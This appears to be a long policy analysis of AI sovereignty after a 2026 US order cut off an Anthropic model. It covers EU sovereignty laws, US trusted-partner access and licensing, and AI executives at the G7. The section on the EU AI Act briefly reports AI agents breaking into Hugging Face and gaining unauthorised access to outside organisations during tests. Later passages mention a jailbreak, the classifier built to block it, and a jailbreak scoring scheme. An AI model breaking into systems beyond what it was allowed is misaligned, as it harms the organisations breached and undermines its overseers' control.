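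This approach kept the conversation friendly but produced no written promise on access. In her public remarks, von der Leyen did not demand notice before another shutdown.

### Canada, middle powers and mutual dependence

Carney argued that Canada should build out its own AI and diversify its suppliers. This fitted a broader plan he set out at Davos in January 2026, when he urged joint action by middle powers, meaning countries with considerable wealth and influence that cannot set the world's rules alone. On AI, he wanted like-minded democracies to cooperate so they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

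The economic reasoning is sound, because few middle powers can afford a frontier laboratory, but several could share the cost of computing power and promise to buy from one another's developers. Aidan Gomez's call for democracies to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the first supports this plan, since a strong Canadian or European model would give middle powers something to use if Washington cut off access to the best one. Competition among the middle powers is an obstacle. Gomez's company, Cohere, and France's Mistral both sell language models to businesses, and each government would like its own company to win.

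Arthur Mensch of Mistral put more faith in the mutual dependence of supply chains, which was his theme at the lunch. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* notes that Europe is the leading producer of the machines that make chips. American laboratories need chips made with those machines, so Europe has something to bargain with.

This kind of dependence discourages a long conflict better than it prevents a sudden cut-off. If Europe stopped exporting chipmaking machines, factories could keep using the ones they had. The American laboratories might not notice for months, whereas Fable 5 was offline within hours. Withholding the machines would also hurt European manufacturers, so Washington might doubt that Europe would do it.

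### Three meanings of AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's ability to use and develop AI without another state or a foreign company being able to cut it off. Politicians use the term for three aims: secure access to foreign models, computing power at home, and models developed at home. We can see how they differ by imagining a hospital in Lyon that uses Fable 5 to summarise patient records and a bank in Frankfurt that uses it to find flaws in its software. Both have relied on the model for a year when an order like the June 12 directive arrives.

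**Secure access** would mean a guarantee from the US government that the model stays available, for example through a standing licence for hospitals and banks in allied countries. A contract with Anthropic would not be enough, since the company faced criminal penalties if it kept serving foreigners. A licence would have kept both organisations running with the best model, but Washington could cancel it, so this kind of sovereignty would still depend on the US.

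**Domestic computing** means data centres on European soil, preferably under European ownership. They would not have helped by themselves, because the order applied to the models wherever they ran, so Anthropic would have had to switch off Fable 5 even in a Paris data centre. But they would have given the hospital and the bank a safe place to run a replacement. They would also protect against an order requiring American cloud companies to stop serving foreign customers.

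**Domestic models** would have remained available under the order. A French company that trained its own model would not need an American licence to keep offering it to a hospital in Lyon. If the hospital had a copy on its own servers, even the developer could not easily withdraw it. Keeping a local copy is fairly practical because running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that organisations can run large language models locally on powerful servers. But if the French company rented its servers from an American cloud provider, an order against that provider could still stop the service.

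| Meaning of sovereignty | Would the hospital and the bank have kept running? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure access | Yes, if the US government had exempted them | Washington could withdraw the exemption |
| Domestic computing | Only after switching to another model | Does not supply the replacement model |
| Domestic models | Yes, if they ran on computers outside American control | Probably less capable than the best American models |

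A somewhat weaker model can still summarise patient records well enough, provided staff check its work. A weaker model is a bigger problem for a bank, because attackers with a better model than the bank's defenders may find flaws that the bank has missed. Europe therefore has a strong reason to seek secure access to the best models for cybersecurity, even if it also develops good ones of its own.

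A cheaper way to prepare for an emergency would be for the hospital to keep a copy of an open-weight model on a server in Europe. Nobody could switch the copy off remotely, even if the model came from an American or Chinese developer. Europe would still depend on foreign developers for improved versions, and many banks would hesitate to trust a Chinese model with their software. But the backup would take weeks to set up, while a new European frontier laboratory would take years.

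### Europe's computing power and models

The United States and China have 90% of the world's computing power, and Europe shares the remaining 10% with Japan, India, the Gulf states and everyone else. According to Blancato, the EU's data centres can draw up to 12 gigawatts of electricity.

European companies also control little of the computing power that Europeans use. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts EU providers' share of the European cloud market at 15%, down from 29% in 2017, while three American companies hold over 70%. The EU makes about 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends on the United States and East Asia for the advanced chips used in AI. It gets more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property from outside the bloc.

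Europe also produces few leading models. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. The count doesn't measure the models' quality, but it shows how heavily Europe's hopes for home-grown AI depend on a few developers, above all Mistral.

Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. Because the weights are public, a hospital or bank with enough hardware can run the model without permission from Mistral or the US government. This makes its access harder to cut off than access to any closed American model. Large 4 still lags in quality, since the strongest models available to the public come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. It gives Europe a usable fallback, but a bank that wants the best cyber defence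 still has to get it from the United States.

### The technology sovereignty package

The Commission presented its plan to reduce these dependencies on 3 June 2026, nine days before the shutdown. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for technologies that "keep our hospitals running". The package contains two draft laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, along with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for fitting data centres into the energy system.

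| Part of the package | Main aims | Investment the Commission says is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | More advanced chipmaking, more demand for European chips | €120 billion |
| Data centres | At least triple the EU's capacity, with permits inside 12 months in special zones | €200 billion by 2036 |
| Cloud and AI programmes | New technology and large computing centres for AI developers | €100 billion |
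| Open-source strategy | Alternatives to foreign proprietary software | €2 billion over seven years |

The sums add up to €422 billion, but most of this is not public money. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the figures as mainly "mobilisation targets", meaning investment the Commission hopes to attract by putting in some public funds first. Private companies would pay for most of the data centres. The chip figure includes around €30 billion for an advanced European factory, according to Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy*.

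The most relevant part for AI developers is the "gigafactories", computing centres that would each have the computing power of at least 75,000 advanced AI chips. They would let European companies train large models without renting American computers. Digital Watch's *The EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power* said the Commission expected to invite bids in July. Nineteen smaller AI Factories were already coming into operation.

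For users, the biggest change would be a ranking of cloud services by how well they resist foreign control. Public bodies would assess their own risks and choose one of four levels. Level 1 requires the provider to keep and process data in the EU, which the large American companies can do. Level 2 requires more independence from foreign countries, which Blancato thinks American companies could achieve through joint ventures in which a European partner holds the majority. Level 3 requires Europeans to own and control the provider, unless the Commission makes an exception. Level 4 allows no foreign interference, and Blancato expects only about 1% of public-sector data to need it.

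This system would help a public hospital less than von der Leyen's remark suggests. If the hospital chose level 1, it could still run everything on an American cloud. Even a secure level 4 cloud would not give the hospital a replacement for Fable 5. The private bank would not have to use the ranking, but could use it to compare suppliers.

Neither draft was law by late November. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both agree on the text. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 11 November that members of the Parliament wanted the cloud law to give Europe more control over essential technology and help its industry grow. A week later, the Parliament's researchers still listed the cloud law as a proposal. They found support among European organisations and complaints, mostly from outside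 the EU, that it was discriminatory.

### Cost, duplication, delay and American chips

Europe's higher energy prices make computing expensive. Blancato doubts that Europe can add so many data centres without raising electricity bills, and they would also make the EU's climate goals harder to reach. The public share of the money would compete with defence and health spending. Insurance can be worth buying even if it is never used, but Europe could get some protection for much less by storing open-weight models and paying for servers to run them.

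A related worry is that if every government supports its own AI company, Europe may end up with several weak models that do the same things. Joint efforts can also go wrong. The chief executive of Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, later said there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to Raconteur. The new ranking would supply a definition, but member states would enforce it, so American providers could look for contracts in countries that apply it loosely. France and Germany also disagree about how strongly to favour European suppliers.

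Two industry groups have attacked the draft law for opposite reasons. The CCIA, which is backed by large American cloud companies, calls it discriminatory and unworkable, according to Fierce Network's *Sovereignty plays starring role in EU plan to triple data center capacity*. CISPE, which represents European providers, says most independent European companies could not meet the law's conditions, so it would increase dependence on American technology (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). Both groups want easier terms for their members, but CISPE's complaint is more damaging because a law that shuts out small European providers would defeat its own purpose. Blancato sees a similar risk in the plan to speed up permits, since American companies already have the money to build in the new zones.

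The timetable is harder to defend. The first Chips Act took about two years to pass. After a similar delay, the Commission's plan to triple data centre capacity would take another five to seven years. If Amodei and Hassabis are right that AI will surpass humans within five years, the most important period will be over before much of that capacity exists. If progress is slower, the investment will look wiser. Either way, Europe will need access to American models in the meantime, which is why its leaders kept asking for cooperation.

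Even the finished data centres would probably contain American chips. The Commission hopes the gigafactories will create demand for European designs. The EU's share of chip production has stayed at 8–10% since the 1990s, and Blancato expects the Chips Act 2.0 to raise European manufacturing only modestly. He thinks a stronger industry in designing specialised AI chips is more realistic.

Relying on American chips is less dangerous than relying on American models. Washington can have a model switched off in an evening, whereas if it banned new chip sales, the chips already in European data centres would keep working. Europe would fall behind over the following years as the hardware aged, but hospitals and banks would have time to adjust. Running a European model on American chips is therefore an improvement, though it falls well short of full independence.

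### The EU's powers under the AI Act

The EU also has some power over American developers through its AI Act, which applies to any company offering a general-purpose model in the bloc. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first serious use of these powers in October. The Commission's AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office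 Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitored the use of their models.

Constantin (2026) noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches this far. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that an agent breaking into a real company's systems is no longer in a laboratory test. The companies could reply that they never intended the agent to leave the test environment.

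These powers could give Europeans access to evidence like that about Fable 5, which only Anthropic and the US government had seen in June. They cannot force the US government to share a model. The strongest penalty, taking a model off the European market, would affect the hospital in Lyon in much the same way as an American export ban. The Commission is therefore more likely to use fines and demands for information. A developer that found those too burdensome could release its models later in Europe than elsewhere.

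Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of the month. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

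## Washington's control over access and the trusted partners scheme

Washington has more power than the European Commission because the leading developers must obey US orders wherever their customers are. The Commission can fine American developers, but it cannot make the US government share a model. US officials used their power in June 2026 on national security grounds, and they had a better case than many critics at Évian suggested.

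### The June executive order

On 2 June, ten days before the directive against Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In it, he refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but accepts that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

Under the order, officials secretly test the hacking abilities of the most capable models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The government can also help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public could wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before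 the release to trusted partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* instead describes it as coming before public release.

The section on frontier models in Trump's order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, a website on law and national security, he could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it, and the order cites none. The June 12 directive relied on export controls, which Congress has authorised, although lawyers disputed whether they cover the use of a model over the internet.

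The order offers nothing to other countries. Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence, but he does not mention allies.

### The case for American control

A model that can find unknown flaws in the software of banks and power stations is a security asset, whoever built it. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and "all but the most skilled human security experts". A hostile intelligence service that obtained the model before defenders repaired their systems could stockpile flaws to use later. Governments control weapons exports for similar reasons, even when private companies make the weapons.

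The government would also have to deal with the consequences of an attack. If criminals used an American model to shut down hospitals, voters would blame the president, and no developer could organise the national response. A developer earns money from every new customer but suffers only part of the harm if one of them turns out to be a spy. It also knows less than the government about what foreign services are attempting, and officials often cannot reveal what they know. Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics, but this need for secrecy could be an innocent reason for leaving them out.

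National controls are also fast. Lutnick's directive took effect on the day he sent it, whereas a treaty could take years. It was also reversible, and the government lifted the export controls on both models 18 days later. Nobody can take back what a foreign service learns before a model is restricted, so an official who is unsure has good reason to restrict it first and investigate afterwards.

Uljan Sharka, who attended the lunch as head of the Italian developer Domyn, did not blame Trump. "They were pushed and forced to take action," he told POLITICO. The National explained that he was referring to Anthropic's promotion of its models as highly capable of finding flaws. He has a point, because Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos was too risky to distribute widely, and an administration that ignored the warning would have looked negligent after an attack. Sharka runs a rival company,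 so he had little reason to defend Anthropic. His explanation accounts for the decision to act, but it doesn't explain why Washington treated allies like adversaries.

The argument is strongest for a short emergency. After the first few days, officials have time to consult allies, and excluding them has drawbacks. Anthropic had already given Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some organisations that work in health care, power and water. When such organisations find and report flaws in widely used software, Americans benefit from the repairs too. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that the restrictions could also slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

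### What the trusted partners scheme would have done

The trusted partners scheme was a possible answer to the allies' complaint. The Financial Times reported it first, and Reuters followed on 16 June, citing three diplomatic sources. They said representatives of several countries had discussed wider access with American officials, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the summit's opening dinner the night before. The Jerusalem Post published the Reuters report as *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

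One source said the partners could be countries or companies. They would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. A White House official did not confirm the scheme, saying only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and was still working on the security concerns. Diplomats quoted by The National appealed to Washington's interests, arguing that partners who exchanged innovations could help stop China from catching up.

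On 17 June, Reuters reported that the leaders were still discussing the idea. One of its sources had said that no statement on it was expected that day, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

The reports left out most of what a hospital or bank would need to know, including which models the scheme would cover, who would choose the partners and what conditions they would have to meet. They also did not specify whether Washington could remove a partner without notice, which was the allies' main worry after the shutdown.

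Who got access would have depended on whether the scheme admitted whole countries or individual companies. If Italy qualified as a country, a small clinic in Naples would get access, but so would any Italian company that a foreign intelligence service had infiltrated. If companies had to qualify one by one, officials could check each applicant's security, but large firms with offices in Washington would probably get through first. Banks would have been obvious candidates, because experts feared that Mythos could help attackers break into their systems. The Star noted that no European bank had access to it.

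Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* called the scheme a summit compromise that depended on "a clearly defined circle of trust", but nobody had publicly defined one. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* more accurately called it "an idea floated over dinner".

### The chip tiers of January 2025

Washington had already tried to control AI chips by ranking countries. In January 2025, during Joe Biden's last days in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers.

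| Tier | Countries at the Évian lunch | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The other six G7 members and South Korea | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries | Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya | National caps, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centre operators |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, such as China and Russia | None | Almost none |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", and promised a replacement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, suggested several forms the replacement could take, including a stricter, untiered worldwide licensing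 system and controls aimed at chip-smuggling hotspots.

Tiers make access predictable. A company in Tokyo could look up its country's tier and plan a data centre years ahead. Officials would not have to review every order from a close ally, so they could concentrate on buyers they had doubts about.

A similar list for models might have let Lutnick exempt allies in his letter to Anthropic. Even then, Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so allied organisations would still have had to verify their staff in advance, as they might for other sensitive technology.

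The resentment comes from the same list, because every country can see from its tier how far Washington trusts it. Ten members of the European Union were in the top tier and the other 17 were not, although all 27 share a single market. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle tier with Kenya and Brazil. India, which later pressed for access at Évian, was in that tier too. Countries that feel slighted may buy from China instead, which would defeat one of the purposes of the controls. Al Majalla saw the same danger in ranking allies for access to models, because some members of the Western camp would get broad access and others only limited access.

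Ranking countries also works better for controlling access to chips than to models, because officials can count the chips in a shipment and data centres stay in one place. People can use a model from almost anywhere, and someone in a trusted country can still misuse it. A scheme for models would therefore need checks on individual users and what they do, whichever countries it admitted.

### How Anthropic's models came back

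Macron said at the summit that he expected progress on access within weeks. American organisations benefited first. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The partners were more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

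Lutnick used "trusted partners" much as Trump had in his June order, to mean selected users who get a powerful model before others do. CNA's headline, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), could have led anyone who had followed the summit to conclude mistakenly that the scheme for allies had begun.

The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, the public model, returned to users worldwide the next day, about as quickly as Macron had hoped. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about its other partners at home and abroad, even though the order requiring a licence no longer applied.

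Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. It promised the government expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, and computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which sounds like a broader aim than fixing a jailbreak. Anthropic made these promises to the US government, though it said it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination.

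Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Its draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work an attacker needs to do to use it
- how easily other people can discover it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic is right that older models could do the same things. Officials could still disagree about the score, but they would have to explain which part they disputed.

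### GPT-5.6 and the licensing argument

OpenAI previewed its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It gave access only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to do so and that it had told officials who the partners were. Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had also approved them. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

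A week later, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that all this amounts to a licensing system, most fully in his paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In his account, the government now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No law requires developers to ask permission, but they all saw what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to limit its launch only two weeks later.

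The administration can reply that a licence is a legal permission and that Trump's order expressly avoids creating one. That is formally correct, but it would matter more if developers felt free to refuse. A company that depends on government contracts or plans to sell shares would take a serious risk by refusing. The best test would be a developer releasing a covered model against officials' wishes. If the government did nothing, Conner's argument would look much weaker.

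Conner opposes the administration on many other subjects, but he concedes that its restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another president might have imposed them. He objects mainly to the government working in secret and without clear limits. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

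The secrecy continued after the models returned. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that officials had finished the voluntary framework by early August but had no plans to publish it. The framework reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the fear that foreign spies will obtain dangerous models, since anyone can download an open one. It makes sense only while open American models are much less capable than the best closed ones.

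By September, companies were eager to join the programme that gave trusted partners early access, but they did not know how it worked (The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*). Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, had already called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. For allies, the most important uncertainty was whether the framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments at all. Conner (2026) still listed this as unresolved on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal website Lawfare.

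### The White House accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's term for AI.

The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They would monitor their models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. They also promised to make sure models did not hack into systems in unintended ways, which several had recently done during tests.

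The accord creates no legal duties, though Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding. Trump also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The accord was a surprising end to a summer in which the government had withdrawn one company's models and delayed another's, and it left the government's powers to do so in place.

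Mascellino's account of the accord does not address access for allies. Auditors might produce evidence useful to European or Japanese officials, but they would report to the company's board. The companies could choose to share the findings with other governments.

The close relationship between Trump and the executives also makes unpublished rules harder to trust. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation did not spare OpenAI from having to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. But it is hard to show that a decision was fair when nobody outside the government can read the criteria.

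### No record of a scheme for allies

There is no public record of the United States or the G7 adopting the trusted partners scheme by early December 2026. The scheme does not appear in the leaders' statements, and nobody has published a list of partners, a set of conditions or a way to apply. Individual foreign organisations may have private arrangements, but these would not amount to the scheme Reuters described.

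Washington did create something comparable for physical goods. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. According to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026), the State Department started a programme under the same name in August to speed up trade in such materials with allies. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". The difference arises because the United States needs other countries' minerals and chipmaking machines but can develop frontier models at home.

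### Discretion, criteria or contract

After June, allies' access depended in practice on American discretion. It could instead depend on contracts with the developers, or on agreed criteria that would let any hospital or bank that met them use a model.

Europeans had already tried to secure access through contracts. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, PPC Land reported, but in mid-June the EU was still trying to get it. OpenAI was arranging access to GPT-5.5 for NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Newsquawk's *The US and Europe have discussed creating a "trusted partner" scheme*. The 12 June directive did not cover GPT-5.5. A contract can set prices, notice periods and compensation, but a developer cannot promise to disobey its own government. An agreement between governments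 would be firmer, though Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security.

Agreed criteria would give users more certainty. An organisation might have to verify its staff, keep records of how they use the model and report any jailbreak within a day. It would then keep its access unless officials could point to a specific danger. But a foreign intelligence service could study the criteria and set up a company that met them. Some warnings would also come from secret sources that officials could not reveal to every partner.

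The best approach depends partly on facts that governments could collect. Developers could compare how often vetted users in allied countries and in the United States misuse models or give others access. If the rates are similar, nationality is a poor reason to exclude anyone. The choice also depends on how long a dangerous capability remains rare. If other models catch up within a few months, shutting out allies leaves them less protected and does little to keep the capability from attackers. Strict American control would be more worthwhile if the lead lasted several years.

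Governments could also test the criteria on past cases. Independent experts could score old jailbreaks without knowing how officials had reacted, then check which ones attackers later used. If the experts could use the scores to identify the dangerous ones, officials would need much less discretion. The administration's argument would be stronger if serious cases could be recognised only with classified intelligence.

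For now, the events of June support combining agreed criteria with a short emergency power. Under that arrangement, Lutnick could still have stopped Mythos 5 overnight, but he would have had to give allied governments a reason within days or restore access for their hospitals and power companies.

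## Whether company heads belong at the leaders' table

Some commentators concluded from the lunch at Évian that the heads of AI companies now ranked with heads of state. Others thought the companies were trying to influence their own regulation before governments had written any binding rules.

### The claim that companies are like states

Axios made the boldest claim, writing that AI companies "are now the equivalent of nation-states" and that the leaders had treated the executives "as peers". Its evidence was mostly protocol: the seats among the leaders, Altman's separate meetings, and the photographs with Macron and the French flag, for which the executives sat in a chair normally used by a president or prime minister.

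In a July article for Brookings, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, called the leaders "sovereigns of geography" and the executives "sovereigns of intelligence". He used these terms because a handful of companies control capabilities that governments, businesses and citizens depend on. He wanted to know how elected leaders could govern businesses that affect local communities but operate beyond any one country's jurisdiction, and he did not want governments to defer to those businesses.

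Protocol is poor evidence of power because the host decides it. *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Macron had personally invited Altman. A photograph with a flag shows that Macron wanted good relations with his guest, but it gives the guest no new powers.

The legal definition of a state is a better test. Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Political theorists often add that only the state may lawfully use force within its borders.

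A frontier AI company does not meet the definition of a state. Its customers are not a population, since they can leave by cancelling a subscription. Its offices and data centres stand on land that governments control. It can close a user's account but cannot arrest anyone. It can sign contracts and voluntary pledges with governments, as several companies did at the White House in September, but it cannot sign treaties.

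The executives did not even sign a pledge at Évian. Only governments adopted the text on a stronger approach to protecting children, although Mahli (2026) wrote in *The G7's Flexible Reset*, a paper for a Moroccan think tank, that "leaders and executives committed" to that approach.

The June 12 directive is the clearest evidence against the claim, because Anthropic could only comply and protest. Altman acknowledged at the lunch that governments ranked above his company, telling the leaders he appreciated "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room".

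Other companies have come much closer to being states. The English East India Company ruled large parts of India, kept its own army and made treaties with local rulers, until the British government took over its territories in 1858.

### Power without statehood

Mahli's description of the AI companies as "quasi-diplomatic players" is more defensible. He argued that they now have capabilities that used to belong mainly to states, such as control over critical infrastructure and future defence technology. In *The Company They Keep*, a commentary for the G7 Research Group, Behram (2026) similarly argued that the G7 was increasingly organising itself around "power it does not formally hold".

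The events of June support this view. The US government could order Fable 5 offline, but only Anthropic's engineers could repair it by training a new classifier, so officials spent more than two weeks dealing with the company whose product they had restricted. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations said in CNBC's *'A signal of where power sits'* (2026) that heads of state who want to make credible commitments on AI "now need the cooperation, if not endorsement," of the few executives building it.

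Behram compared the executives with another guest at the summit, the president of the United Arab Emirates. His country had just left OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, after 59 years, and could now pump as much oil as it liked. The comparison also shows how limited the companies' power is, since Anthropic could not decide whether to sell Fable 5 in France. A company's influence also depends on its technical lead, because governments need it much less if a competitor releases an equally good model.

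This distinction between companies and states does little to reassure countries that buy American AI. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as saying that countries cut off from advanced models could find themselves in "an extremely vulnerable position". A hospital that loses access to a model suffers the same harm whether the company or the US government cut it off, so European leaders had good reason to talk to both.

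### The internet executives at Deauville

Company heads had already met the group's leaders at Deauville in 2011, when it was the G8 and included Russia. Brookings overlooked that session when it described France's invitation to the AI executives as "an unprecedented move" in August.

Six company heads met the leaders there for an hour, according to a press release from the e-G8 Forum (2011), the conference that sent them:

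- Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook
- Eric Schmidt of Google
- Hiroshi Mikitani of Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer
- Yuri Milner of Digital Sky Technologies, a Russian investment company
- Stéphane Richard of France Telecom-Orange
- Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis, who led the delegation

A photograph in the Barack Obama Presidential Library's *G8 Summit Deauville 2011* shows Zuckerberg and Schmidt with all eight national leaders.

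The seating and private meetings that impressed Axios also had precedents in 2011. A photograph published by CBS News showed Zuckerberg sitting beside José Manuel Barroso, then president of the European Commission. AFP's *Facebook founder befriends French president* (2011) reported that Zuckerberg had also visited Nicolas Sarkozy at the Élysée palace during the forum, between the French president's meetings with his cabinet and with Japan's prime minister. The Independent was already asking whether the politicians or the internet executives at Deauville were really the more powerful group.

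The main difference was how the executives prepared. The e-G8 Forum brought more than 1,500 people to Paris for two days of debate. Participants reviewed the debates in an open session at the end, and the delegation drafted its message to the leaders from the results. The forum later published a summary of what the delegation had said, including its admission that participants still disagreed about privacy, intellectual property and cybercrime.

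Despite this openness, Reporters Without Borders and other groups held a news conference to complain that the forum gave a voice mainly to big business, Gadgets 360 reported. Corporate influence was a reasonable worry, since sponsors had paid for the event. The forum also produced few concrete recommendations, according to Arab News.

Access did not guarantee agreement either. *Facebook founder Zuckerberg tells G8 summit* (Wintour, 2011) reports that Zuckerberg told the leaders excessive regulation would not work. The leaders still warned in their communiqué that the internet threatened privacy and intellectual property.

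### The Pope and the AI summits

Francis became the first pope to address the G7 when he spoke about AI at its 2024 summit in Borgo Egnazia, Italy, according to AP's *Pope Francis becomes the first pontiff to address the Group of Seven* (2024). The Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024) lists separate meetings scheduled with nine national leaders and the head of the International Monetary Fund.

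Pope Francis's visit shows that the G7 could invite an outsider who sold no AI products to speak about AI, but it is not a precedent for inviting companies, because he was a head of state. He argued that no innovation is neutral, because every technology is partly "an arrangement of power" that lets some people act and stops others. He said that "the onus is on politics" to create the conditions for using AI well. The Vatican published his full prepared text.

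France had also put company heads beside political leaders at its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch called for AI that served the public interest and criticised reliance on huge models "in the hands of a handful of tech companies".

At the next summit, in Delhi in 2026, 13 technology leaders stood on stage as the host beckoned them to raise their joined hands. An Associated Press report carried by the radio station WPTF said that Altman and Amodei avoided touching and raised their fists instead. Executives and political leaders had therefore shared stages before Évian, though at events specifically about AI.

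| Meeting | Outside guests | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| G8 at Deauville, 2011 | Six heads of internet, telecoms and advertising companies | The debates behind their message and a summary of it |
| G7 at Borgo Egnazia, 2024 | Pope Francis, for a session on AI | His full prepared text |
| AI summit in Delhi, 2026 | 13 technology leaders on stage | What happened on stage |
| G7 at Évian, 2026 | Representatives of 12 AI and software companies | Excerpts, interviews and partial government summaries |

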